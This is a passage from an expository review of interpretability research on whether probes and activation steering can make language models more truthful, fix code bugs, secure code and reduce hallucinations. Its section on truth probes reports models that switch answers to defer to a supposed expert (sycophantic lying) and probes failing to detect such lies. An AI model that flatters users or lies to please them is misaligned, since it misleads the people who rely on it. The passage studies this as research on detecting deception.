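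In a later paper, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested which questions benefit from steering toward truth. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, then steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions that each tracked truth in a single domain. On average, this raised the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The effect was roughly twice as large where the unsteered model was already most confident in the correct answer, and close to zero where it favored the wrong one. Steering along a direction that detected truth across all domains slightly lowered the odds. These effects are far too small to explain the gain on TruthfulQA, but steering seems to have reinforced answers the model already preferred.

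### How Distributed Alignment Search finds a subspace

Steering starts from a known direction. *Distributed Alignment Search*, or DAS, looks for a direction, or a subspace made of several, by its effect on the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a network computes a particular intermediate result.

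The basic operation is a swap. The researchers run the model on a "base" input and a "source" input, copy part of the source's activations into the base run, and check whether the output changes in the way their theory predicts. DAS copies only what lies in a subspace:

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular vectors of length 1. The model stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. The method's score is the share of swaps that do.

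Geiger and colleagues illustrate why the search is necessary with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad\qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. For the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for (0, 1) it is 0.60, so both answers are right. If $h_1$ stored the first input, then copying $h_1$ from the first case into the second should turn the answer to "true". The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". But $h_1$ and $h_2$ are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. After undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate does give "true". The network stores the first input across both numbers, and DAS can learn the rotation that recovers it.

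To apply this to correctness, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) searches for a subspace where swapping the contents between correct and incorrect samples flips the model's prediction. A subspace that passes this test clearly controls the prediction, but it is much less clear whether it represents correctness.

Geiger and colleagues ran into this with a language model they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as when "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, and every swap gave the predicted output. Closer analysis showed that the subspace held a separate representation of each word and none of the relation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* likewise warns that swapping a subspace can have the intended effect on behavior even when the subspace isn't the feature researchers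 take it for.

The search can also find structure that isn't in the model. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper therefore uses only linear subspaces and counts only DAS's improvement over baselines that include random subspaces.

### A subspace that looked like arithmetic truth

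In 2026, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applied DAS to arithmetic verification, which means judging whether a calculation is right. In three instruction-tuned models, it found a subspace that could steer incorrect verdicts toward correct ones. By the field's usual standards, this would be good evidence that the models represent arithmetic truth in that subspace and use it.

The study then trained two probes, one to predict the true verdict and one to predict the model's own verdict. On held-out samples, the first performed at chance and the second was right every time. The subspace encoded which verdict the model was leaning toward, whether or not that verdict was correct.

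These results are consistent because the information about truth came from the experimenter's labels. Suppose that a model rejects the correct equation 37 + 15 = 52. Copying in the subspace's values from an equation it accepted will make it accept this one too, which corrects its verdict. If the model correctly rejects 37 + 15 = 53, the same operation would make it accept a false equation. The subspace controls whether the model accepts or rejects an equation, but the experimenter has to know which verdict is right, so a user who doesn't already have the answers can't correct the model's mistakes this way.

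*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, a small personal project, used a linear probe to separate five-digit addition problems that the model got right from those it got wrong. The probe's AUROC was 1.0, but steering along its direction flipped at most 9.8% of answers. Steering toward the correct digit flipped all of them, but this method requires knowing the correct digit in advance.

Given the chance result, the models' verdicts on the held-out samples presumably carried little information about the truth. If the verdicts had usually been right, a probe could have beaten chance by copying them. The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first. The study found that this worked by bypassing the subspace, so editing the subspace doesn't reproduce what the written reasoning does.

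The rest of the activations may still encode the truth. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes on its full activations just before it answered. Their dataset contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a probe couldn't reliably find the correct answer by copying the model's answer. Probes for the first digit of the model's answer reached about 92% accuracy, and probes for the first digit of the correct answer also passed 90%.

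Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by testing them at an early layer. There, the probes could read the digits of both input numbers almost perfectly but could not predict the sum. The correct answer became readable only in the later layers. They cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result that the model fails to turn into its answer.

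The two studies use different tasks and models, so they can't settle the question. Their results are compatible, though, because a model's activations can encode the right answer while the subspace that controls its output carries only the answer the model is going to give. The truth would then be encoded but not used.

### When a model takes back a wrong answer

Arithmetic verdicts are narrow, and the model produces each one in a single forward step. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether a model that has just given a wrong answer retracts it without being asked, which is closer to ordinary use.

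The researchers asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate conversation where Hillary Clinton was born. If the reply contradicted the first answer, the model had the knowledge needed to see its mistake, and the researchers added the question and answer to the test set. They also added correct answers if the model got the separate questions right. The model then continued writing from its original answer.

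The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them on these questions, and the other two models retracted 11% and 13%. On a harder set, which asked for the child of a celebrity's little-known parent, the rates were 15%, 3% and 2%.

Yang and Jia then trained a linear probe on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions, none related to retraction. When applied to the models' own answers, the probe was poor at telling right from wrong but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia conclude that the probe reads a momentary belief, meaning the model's internal judgment of its answer while it is writing. This belief often contradicts what the same model answers when asked separately.

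To test whether the belief causes retraction, they computed the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect answers from the same general-knowledge data. They added or subtracted this vector at the last token of the model's answer. The published rates for Llama 3.1 8B imply the following counts, out of 601 wrong and 601 correct answers:

| Condition | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
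|---|---|---|
| No edit | 155 | 17 |
| Steered toward "my answer is correct" | 4 | 0 |
| Steered toward "my answer is incorrect" | 557 | 523 |
| Fine-tuned on labeled examples, no steering | 508 | 142 |

Steering clearly controls retraction. But the third row is a bad outcome for anyone who wants a more reliable model, because the edit made the model retract 506 correct answers along with 402 wrong ones it had previously let stand. The edit also did more harm than a shift in threshold alone would, since sensitivity fell from about 1.3 to 0.3.

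A more relevant training set doesn't fix this. When Yang and Jia built the vector from correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question, it made the model retract 79% of wrong answers, but only about half of the answers the model retracted were wrong.

The edit changed how Llama responded. Without it, Llama stopped writing right after its answer 74% of the time. With negative steering, it almost never stopped there and tended to add details such as the person's birthplace, which could have helped it check the answer against facts it knew. But it rejected correct answers nearly as often as wrong ones, so the extra text can't have worked mainly as a check.

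Steering looked better on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but it relied on GPT-4.1 to find the mistakes. Yang and Jia took 188 solutions that Llama had got wrong, had GPT-4.1 mark the first mistaken token in each, and steered at that token and the nine before it. Llama reached the right final answer in 71 cases when steered toward "incorrect" and in 33 when steered the opposite way, which suggests that almost any disturbance would fix some of the wrong answers. Because all 188 solutions were wrong to begin with, the test couldn't show whether steering damages correct ones.

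Fine-tuning on labeled examples worked better than steering, as it had in Dong and colleagues' tool-calling experiments. After fine-tuning, the original belief probe also tracked correctness more closely. The labels had improved the belief itself, but the same steering vector could still override it. When steered toward "incorrect", the fine-tuned model retracted all 601 wrong answers and nearly all of the correct ones.

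### How well truth probes carry over to new cases

A detector that relies on surface features of its training statements will fail when those features change. Poulis and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using statements about cities and arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probe had an AUROC near zero on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", meaning it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. It was as though its output depended on whether the city and country matched, regardless of the word "not". The problem went away in the middle layers.

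Choosing a better layer didn't fix the probes' failures on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements about how many cities in a list belong to a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Asking the model whether a factual statement was correct also produced a truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found by just presenting the statement.

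Ying and colleagues are more optimistic that probes generalize. In Llama 3.3 70B, they trained separate probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics, and each probe transferred well to the other four domains. But on two kinds of lying, the probes scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The first was sycophantic lying. The researchers recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie. This separates the model's output from what it answers on its own, so it is close to the test a belief detector should pass. But some switches may have been real changes of mind, since deferring to someone with a PhD in the subject isn't always dishonest.

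In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as the lie. A probe that tracked literal truth should have ranked these examples backward, with an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked honesty toward the user should have scored near 1. The probe scored 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

Training on all the domains together produced a probe that worked on all of them, including both kinds of lying. So a general direction exists, but someone who trains only on facts won't find it, and a new kind of deception may require new training data. Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make transfer harder. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

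### Checks to run before editing

The most informative check uses cases in which the truth and the model's verdict differ. A detector of truth and a detector of the verdict should behave as follows:

| Statement | Model's verdict | Detector that reads truth | Detector that reads the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | High | High |
| True | "False" | High | Low |
| False | "True" | Low | High |
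| False | "False" | Low | Low |

If the four rows contain equal numbers of statements, the verdict carries no information about the truth, and a detector that only reads the verdict will score 50% on truth. It helps to train a second probe on the model's verdicts at the same layer, as the arithmetic study did. If the truth probe scores at chance and the verdict probe is accurate, the detector is not reading the truth. The model may still represent the truth in another layer or subspace, as the results of Sun and colleagues suggest.

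For open questions, the test set should also record what the model answers when asked separately. Every wrong answer in Yang and Jia's data contradicted both the facts and the model's own separate replies, so the data can't distinguish a detector of truth from a detector of stored knowledge. Distinguishing them would require questions the model consistently gets wrong, such as questions about misconceptions it repeats however it is asked.

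A separate check is whether the detector transfers to new topics, negated sentences and different prompts. Transfer makes it less likely that the detector relies on surface features, but a detector of the model's belief could transfer too. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the models' answers, so even where the probes transferred, the results don't show whether they read truth or belief.

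The last comparison is with the model's confidence, which anyone with access to its output probabilities can measure without a probe. Burns and colleagues' unsupervised probe beat the models' calibrated answers by only 4 points. Yang and Jia's belief probe improved on confidence measures by much more. Three measures of uncertainty, based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers, predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.53. Their probe therefore detected something that ordinary confidence scores miss, though it poorly predicted whether the answers were right.

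## Trying to reduce bugs in generated code

It is easier to check whether an edit reduces bugs than whether it makes a model more truthful, because anyone can run the programs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng ran programs that Gemma-2-2b wrote for MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt described a task and gave three test cases, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three. The model always generated its most likely next token, so its programs could change only if the researchers edited the model.

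### Predicting failure before the model writes any code

Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A detector at that point can only predict whether the program that follows will fail, because there is no code yet to contain a bug.

They used half of the problems to search SAE features from all 26 layers, leaving out features that often fire on ordinary text. To predict errors, they picked the feature with the highest t-statistic:

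$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{fail}} - \mu_{\text{pass}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{fail}}^2 / N_{\text{fail}} + \sigma_{\text{pass}}^2 / N_{\text{pass}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the feature's activity before failing or passing programs, ignoring cases where it is silent, and $N$ is the number of programs. For steering, they wanted something more like a switch, so they picked the feature with the highest separation score:

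$$s = f_{\text{pass}} - f_{\text{fail}}$$

where $f$ is the share of programs for which the feature fires at all. The winner scored 0.22, meaning that it fired before 22 percentage points more of the passing programs than of the failing ones. They ran both searches in the opposite direction too, which gave them four features in total.

The error-predicting feature looks very good at first. It flagged 98.5% of the failing programs (its recall), and 70.3% of the programs it flagged did fail (its precision). The usual way of combining the two is the F1 score:

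$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.821$$

But the model passed only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every program as incorrect would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.701, for an F1 of 0.824. The detector's F1 is slightly lower.

The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 388 programs, of which 272 failed and 116 passed. On those numbers, the detector flagged 268 of the failing programs and 113 of the passing ones. Of the seven programs it left unflagged, four failed. Its AUROC of about 0.6 means that the feature's activity predicts failure slightly better than chance, but at the threshold used, the flags barely distinguish failing programs from passing ones.

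Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code, because the feature for predicting success had an F1 of only 0.504. The failure rate better explains the difference between the two features' F1 scores. The success feature beats the F1 of 0.460 obtained by predicting that every program will pass, while the error feature doesn't beat the equivalent baseline of predicting that every program will fail. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6.

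Two of the study's other results have the same problem. The error detector's F1 rose to 0.986 when the model sampled tokens much more randomly, but flagging every program would score the same if 97% of those programs failed. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, which passed 38.4% of the problems, the detector scored 0.772, while flagging every program would score 0.762.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) suggests that much better predictions are possible. Di Cicco trained a probe on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, using 444 harder programming tasks. This probe also read the last token of the prompt, and predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the first attempt would pass. Long prompts tend to describe hard problems, but the AUROC was still 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length.

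A probe like this may be measuring how difficult the problem is, which helps reviewers decide which programs to check but doesn't help them predict what will go wrong. It also can't distinguish between two attempts at the same problem, because the activations at the end of the prompt are identical for both.

### Fixing some programs and breaking others

To steer the model, Tahimic and Cheng added 29 times the writing vector of the feature that fires before passing programs. They also tried removing directions permanently, by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the chosen direction. As a control, they removed the direction of a feature that didn't distinguish passing from failing programs. The published rates imply these counts:

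| Edit | Failing programs fixed (of 272) | Passing programs broken (of 116) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward "correct" | 11 | 17 |
| Removing the "correct" direction | Not reported | 97 |
| Removing the "incorrect" direction | 6 | Not reported |
| Removing the control direction | 15 | 22 |

If the test results held across 1,000 programs, steering toward "correct" would fix about 28 of the 701 that fail and break about 44 of the 299 that pass, leaving 283 working programs. At those rates, steering would help only a model that failed more than 78% of the time. The net loss could easily be chance, since it comes from just 28 changed programs in the test set, but there is no sign of a gain.

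Some of the fixes are real improvements. One program that was supposed to count how often each character appears in a string returned zero for every character. After steering, the model wrote a loop that counted them. The paper reports that steering had a statistically significant effect. However, the unedited model always writes the same program, so its correction rate is zero by definition, and even a few fixes will look significant next to it. Removing the control direction is a more informative test, and it fixed 15 programs, more than steering toward "correct" did. Removing a direction and steering along one are different edits, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but they show that an irrelevant change to the model can fix programs at about the same rate.

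Removing the "correct" direction broke 83.6% of the passing programs, compared with 19.0% for the control. This shows that writing working programs depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents correctness. The edited model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The feature most promotes spaces, tabs and comment markers, so the direction may have more to do with code layout than with correctness.

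Removing the "incorrect" direction fixed only 2.2% of the failing programs, compared with 5.5% for the control. The search had probably picked the wrong feature. The tokens that feature promotes most are mostly versions of the word "eight", and steering strongly with it made the model write the digit 8 over and over.

This was also a different feature from the one that predicted errors. Tahimic and Cheng never edited that one, so their study doesn't show the effect of suppressing a model's prediction that its code will fail.

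In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used the same direction for reading and steering in diffusion language models. These models start from a partly blank sequence and fill it in over several passes, so in principle they could detect a mistake while they can still change it. The team compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem, so problem difficulty can't explain their probes' AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. In one of these models, DiffuCoder, the probe still worked when the two programs differed by an edit as small as replacing `<` with `<=`, although its AUROC fell to about 0.67.

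Steering DiffuCoder toward "pass" lowered its success rate from 43.3% to 38.8%, while steering it in random directions left the rate at 42.9% on average. Steering toward "fail" lowered it to 29.8%. In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 both without the edit and with the best version of it. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict of "incorrect" is too coarse to guide a repair, since one program may need a different loop condition and another a different algorithm.

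The model's confidence in its tokens may already reflect the signal the probe finds. In DiffuCoder, confidence predicted success almost as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.842. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, confidence did slightly better than the probe.

### Paying more attention to the test cases

An edit could still reduce bugs without the model recognizing any. Tahimic and Cheng measured how the model divided its attention among the parts of the prompt at the last prompt token. Steering toward "correct" raised the test cases' share by 14.6 percentage points and lowered the problem description's share.

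This might help because MBPP's descriptions are short and sometimes vague, while the test cases show the function's name, its arguments and what it should return. A model that misread the description might write the right program after attending more closely to the tests. It would do so without ever having represented its first program as wrong, so the fix would work equally well for noticed and unnoticed bugs. This is one way steering could avoid the limits derived earlier, because the new information comes from the prompt and not from the vector.

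The evidence for it is thin, though. The attention figures are averages and don't separate the 11 fixed programs from the 17 broken ones. If attention rose by the same amount in both groups, the rise can't explain why some programs improved. And since steering broke more programs than it fixed, the result only weakly supports the paper's claim that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests. The edit also changed much else, including how readily the model writes spaces and comments.

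A better experiment would directly increase the model's attention to the test cases and change nothing else in the model. An easier one would repeat the tests at the end of the prompt. If that fixed the same programs, users could get the benefit without editing activations.

### What a bug classifier says about the model

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used SAE features to find bugs in human-written code. They ran buggy and fixed versions of Java functions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They kept the features whose activity differed most between the two versions and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on them to tell buggy functions from fixed ones.

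The best F1 score was 0.89, on a dataset of only 90 recent bugs from GitHub. The test set was a fifth of the data, so that score comes from roughly 36 functions. The best score was 0.76 on Defects4J, which has 488 bugs from open-source projects, and 0.67 on a set of 162 bugs that researchers had inserted on purpose. Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so flagging every function as buggy would also score 0.67.

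Even the random forest's 0.89 is weak evidence that the model recognizes bugs. The random forest is a separate classifier trained on labels. Its score shows that the model's activations differ between buggy and fixed functions, but they would differ anyway because the text does. If fixes tend to add a check for missing values, for example, a classifier can do well by looking for such checks. In one of the study's examples, a function adds a slash to a web address even when no database name follows, and the fix moves the slash inside an existing check.

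Melo and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs trained on randomly initialized models, which have learned nothing, can produce features that look about as interpretable as those from trained models. Their own features may therefore reflect superficial patterns in the code. Some of the features they examine most closely come from the first layer, where a model has done very little processing. They also didn't edit any features, so although the difference between the two versions is encoded, the study doesn't show that either model uses it when writing code.

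*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies the earlier distinction between truth and verdict to code. It examines both whether a program is correct and whether the model's verdict on it is correct. One of its probes is trained only on programs for which the model's verdict is right, so the training data can't separate truth from verdict.

### Steering toward secure code

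Steering has done better at reducing security flaws. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result in *Many Repairs, One Direction*. They built 48,000 pairs of programs that use cryptography, where the two programs in each pair differ in one decision. For example, the secure version might compute a file's fingerprint with SHA-256 while the other uses SHA-1, an older method that attackers can break. In another pair, the secure version might generate a random key while the other has a fixed key written into the program. They computed one direction per model from the differences in activations between the secure and insecure versions, then added it to the model's activations while it wrote new programs.

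Steering increased the share of programs that used the secure option in all five models, by 5 to 15 percentage points, with 6,000 programs for each model and setting. Llama 3.1 8B went from 62% to 77%. Steering also made the code slightly more likely to be malformed in four of the five models, but the share of programs that were both secure and well formed still rose in every model, by 2 to 10 points. Code counted as well formed if it parsed or compiled and made the required calls, but the researchers didn't run functional tests.

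The steering probably worked because insecure choices are unlike most bugs. Without steering, these models already made the secure choice about half the time or more, so they were already capable of it, and a general push toward secure options was enough to make them do it more often. False alarms also do little harm, because a model that was already going to use SHA-256 will usually still use it when pushed. For the MBPP problems, by contrast, no single push is right for every program. Perhaps surprisingly, when Lu and colleagues left out all examples of one kind of misuse, the resulting direction still reduced that kind by 4 to 13 points on average.

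*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Yan and Yao steered Llama 3.1 8B on five types of vulnerability and found that steering tended to work better when the secure versions in the training data fixed the flaw the same way. It worked best on unsafe deserialization, where a program loads data in a format that can run an attacker's code, and the fix is nearly always to switch to a safer format. It had little effect on path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, and the fixes vary more. This is the pattern the explanation predicts, though five types are too few to establish it.

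The same study compared two ways of choosing which attention heads to steer. One uses probes to find the heads that distinguish secure from vulnerable code. The other switches heads off one at a time to find those that influence what the model is likely to write. The two rankings were unrelated. Among the 256 heads with the best probes, the most influential one for each type of vulnerability never ranked higher than about 64th. Steering the influential heads cut cross-site scripting flaws from 55% of programs to 18%, while steering the heads with the best probes only cut them to 53%.

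Making the code more secure often made it less correct. In the cross-site scripting tasks, the share of programs that GPT-4.1 judged correct fell from 90% to 78%. Yan and Yao then added a direction for correctness at a separate set of heads. On unsafe deserialization, this eliminated the detected flaws and raised correctness from 59% to 94%. The result is striking because correctness directions did badly in the studies of general programming. But it covers 51 similar tasks, and Yan and Yao chose the settings on those same tasks. When they chose the settings on separate data, the combined score for security and correctness was still higher than the unedited model's on four of the five types of flaw.

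A high security score can also mean that the model has stopped writing useful code. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) tried putting a comment about security at the top of the file. StarCoder2's security rate reached 82%, but only 20% of its programs worked, and many outputs contained only comments. In all six models they tested, their steering method raised the share of working, secure programs by 1 to 8 points. But steering in the opposite direction also raised it slightly in two of the models, so some of the smaller gains may not come from the security direction.

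### Whether steering fixes bugs that the model missed

Wendlinger and colleagues write that models are often "aware" of flaws while writing insecure code. If so, it is less surprising that steering can reduce these flaws. Their evidence is that activations point away from the security direction at insecure parts of a program, such as a call to an outdated method for storing passwords. They show this with examples but don't measure how often it happens.

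*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which a model writes a vulnerability but often names and fixes it when asked about the code a minute later. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, found the opposite when they asked models directly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B classified about 49% of a balanced set correctly, no better than guessing, and recognized only 23% of the vulnerable code. A probe on its activations was right 79% of the time. Training the probe on labels exaggerates the gap, as with Inference-Time Intervention, but the model still seems to encode some flaws that it doesn't mention.

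None of the steering studies in this section reports its fixes separately for noticed and unnoticed bugs. Yu and colleagues come closest, because they steer the model only at tokens where a probe detects a flaw. They also tried steering at every token:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs with no detected flaw | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Steering only where the probe fires | 84.3% | 82.0% |
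| Steering everywhere | 81.7% | 77.0% |

Steering everywhere produced less secure code than steering only where the probe detected a flaw, and it also solved fewer ordinary programming problems. This suggests that most of the benefit came from fixing flaws the probe detected, because steering everywhere should have done better if it were good at fixing the ones the probe missed. The comparison is imperfect, because steering everywhere presumably means applying the corrections for all nine types of vulnerability at once, which disturbs the model more.

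Whether a model appears to notice a flaw also depends on which layer we probe. *DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) points out that signs of a vulnerability can be spread across layers and become harder to detect near the output. A flaw that a probe misses in the last layer may be easy to detect in an earlier one.

The split test described earlier would answer this question, but it can't be run on Tahimic and Cheng's data. Their detector fired on all but four of the failing programs, which leaves almost no undetected bugs to count. Lu and colleagues could run the test. Their probes recognize insecure code with an AUROC of about 0.8, even on kinds of misuse or programming languages left out of training, and they generated thousands of programs with and without steering from the same prompts and random seeds. They could split the insecure programs from the unedited model into those the probes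 flag and those they miss, then count how many in each group became secure with steering.

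## Trying to reduce invented answers

A language model may make up a city when asked where an obscure basketball player was born. Researchers call this a *hallucination*. The model can avoid it by abstaining, which means declining to answer, or by naming the right city. To abstain at the right times, the model only has to recognize which questions it can't answer, but that recognition doesn't supply the facts it would need to answer them correctly.

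An edit that turned every invented city into "I don't know" would remove all the hallucinations without adding any correct answers. That could still be a large improvement, because people who get no answer can look up the city, while people who get a wrong one may not realize they should.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them, such as one naming the director of *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. The property is therefore a fact about the model,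 so a name can be known to one model and unknown to another.

The team ranked features by how well they separated known names from unknown ones, using the same score that Tahimic and Cheng used for code. They kept the features that worked best across all four kinds of name, and these features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown names also fired more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. This is a useful check because the songs were labeled unknown without using the models' own answers.

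The team then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer for lack of information. When they asked it about unknown names and increased the unknown-name feature on both the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's message, the model declined almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often.

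Declining was the right response to every question in this test, because all the names were unknown. But the edit adds the same vector whatever the name is. With the same feature turned up, the model also declined to say where LeBron James was born, a question it had answered correctly without the edit. Ferrando and colleagues give this as an example and don't report a rate, so it isn't clear how many correct answers the edit would prevent. The number could be large, because the vector they added was about twice as long as the activations.

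Steering the other way made the model invent answers. The unedited model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. With the known-name feature turned up, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

In another example, strengthening the push toward "unknown" changed the model's answers about Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no information about. Without the edit, the model answered that he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200, it responded that it had no access to such details, and at 400, that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800, it changed his name to Leo Barnhart. The edit could make the model abstain or make it incoherent, but it didn't supply the missing facts at any strength.

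### How recognition affects the recall of facts

In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name into its last token. Later heads read facts from that token and move them to the position where the model writes its answer. For example, one of these later heads extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors" from "Kawhi Leonard". The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

Ferrando and colleagues found that turning up the unknown-name feature made the heads attend less to a name, even a famous one, and turning up the known-name feature made them attend more. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature raised attention significantly more than random features in all ten comparisons, and the unknown-name feature lowered it in nine out of ten. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

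This is better evidence of a change in recognition than the invented error message in Claude 3 Sonnet, which an edit to the response alone could have produced. Here the edit changed both how the model looked up facts and what it wrote. It also slightly changed the model's answer when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew the name.

The mechanism also explains why the edit is better at causing mistakes than at fixing them. Reducing attention to "LeBron James" keeps the model from using facts it has, but increasing attention to "Wilson Brown" can't help because the model has no facts about that name to retrieve.

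### Familiar names with missing facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default. When it recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress this default and let it answer. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate those features, so Claude declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers forced the features on, Claude claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

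The same error can happen without an edit, when Claude recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. That was better than a wrong answer, but it didn't make Claude name a paper Karpathy did write.

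Anthropic cautions that its methods capture only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. In a simplified form, its account gives four cases:

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It recognizes the name | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| It does not recognize the name | Unnecessary refusal | Appropriate refusal |

A detector for unknown names can't separate the two cases in the first row, because it doesn't activate in either. Steering toward "unknown" would make the model refuse more often in both, so it would give fewer correct answers as well as fewer invented ones.

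*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) examines how serious this problem is, using LLaMA-3-8B's answers to 12,293 factual prompts. The researchers sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the name in the prompt, which they measured by blocking attention to the name and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. They called an error *associated* if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. An example is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which often appears alongside his name.

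Probes on the model's last token separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but reached only 0.69 on associated errors. The probability of the answer token scored 0.49 on associated errors, no better than guessing. Part of the difference between the two kinds of error is expected, because Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors for a similarity to correct answers. A detector still has to deal with these errors because the model makes them.

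Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to abstain. They used 1,000 unassociated errors, which they replaced with refusals, and 1,000 correct answers, which they left alone. They then measured refusals on 200 unseen cases of each kind. Applying those rates to the full set of answers gives a rough picture of the result:

| Kind of answer | Before training | Share refused after training | Still answered |
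|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 29.5% | 2,472 |
| Wrong, associated with the name | 1,406 | 28% | 1,012 |
| Wrong, not associated | 7,381 | 82% | 1,329 |

Wrong answers fall from 8,787 to 2,341, and accuracy on the questions the model answers rises from 29% to 51%. But correct answers also fall by over 1,000, and the model refuses associated errors at about the same rate as correct answers, so the training didn't teach it to distinguish the two. Training on associated errors instead doesn't help much, since the model then refuses only 33% of them.

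Associated errors matter more for the topics people are likely to ask about. They made up nearly 30% of all errors on the most popular subjects, compared with about 1% on the least popular.

### A perfect detector with little control over refusals

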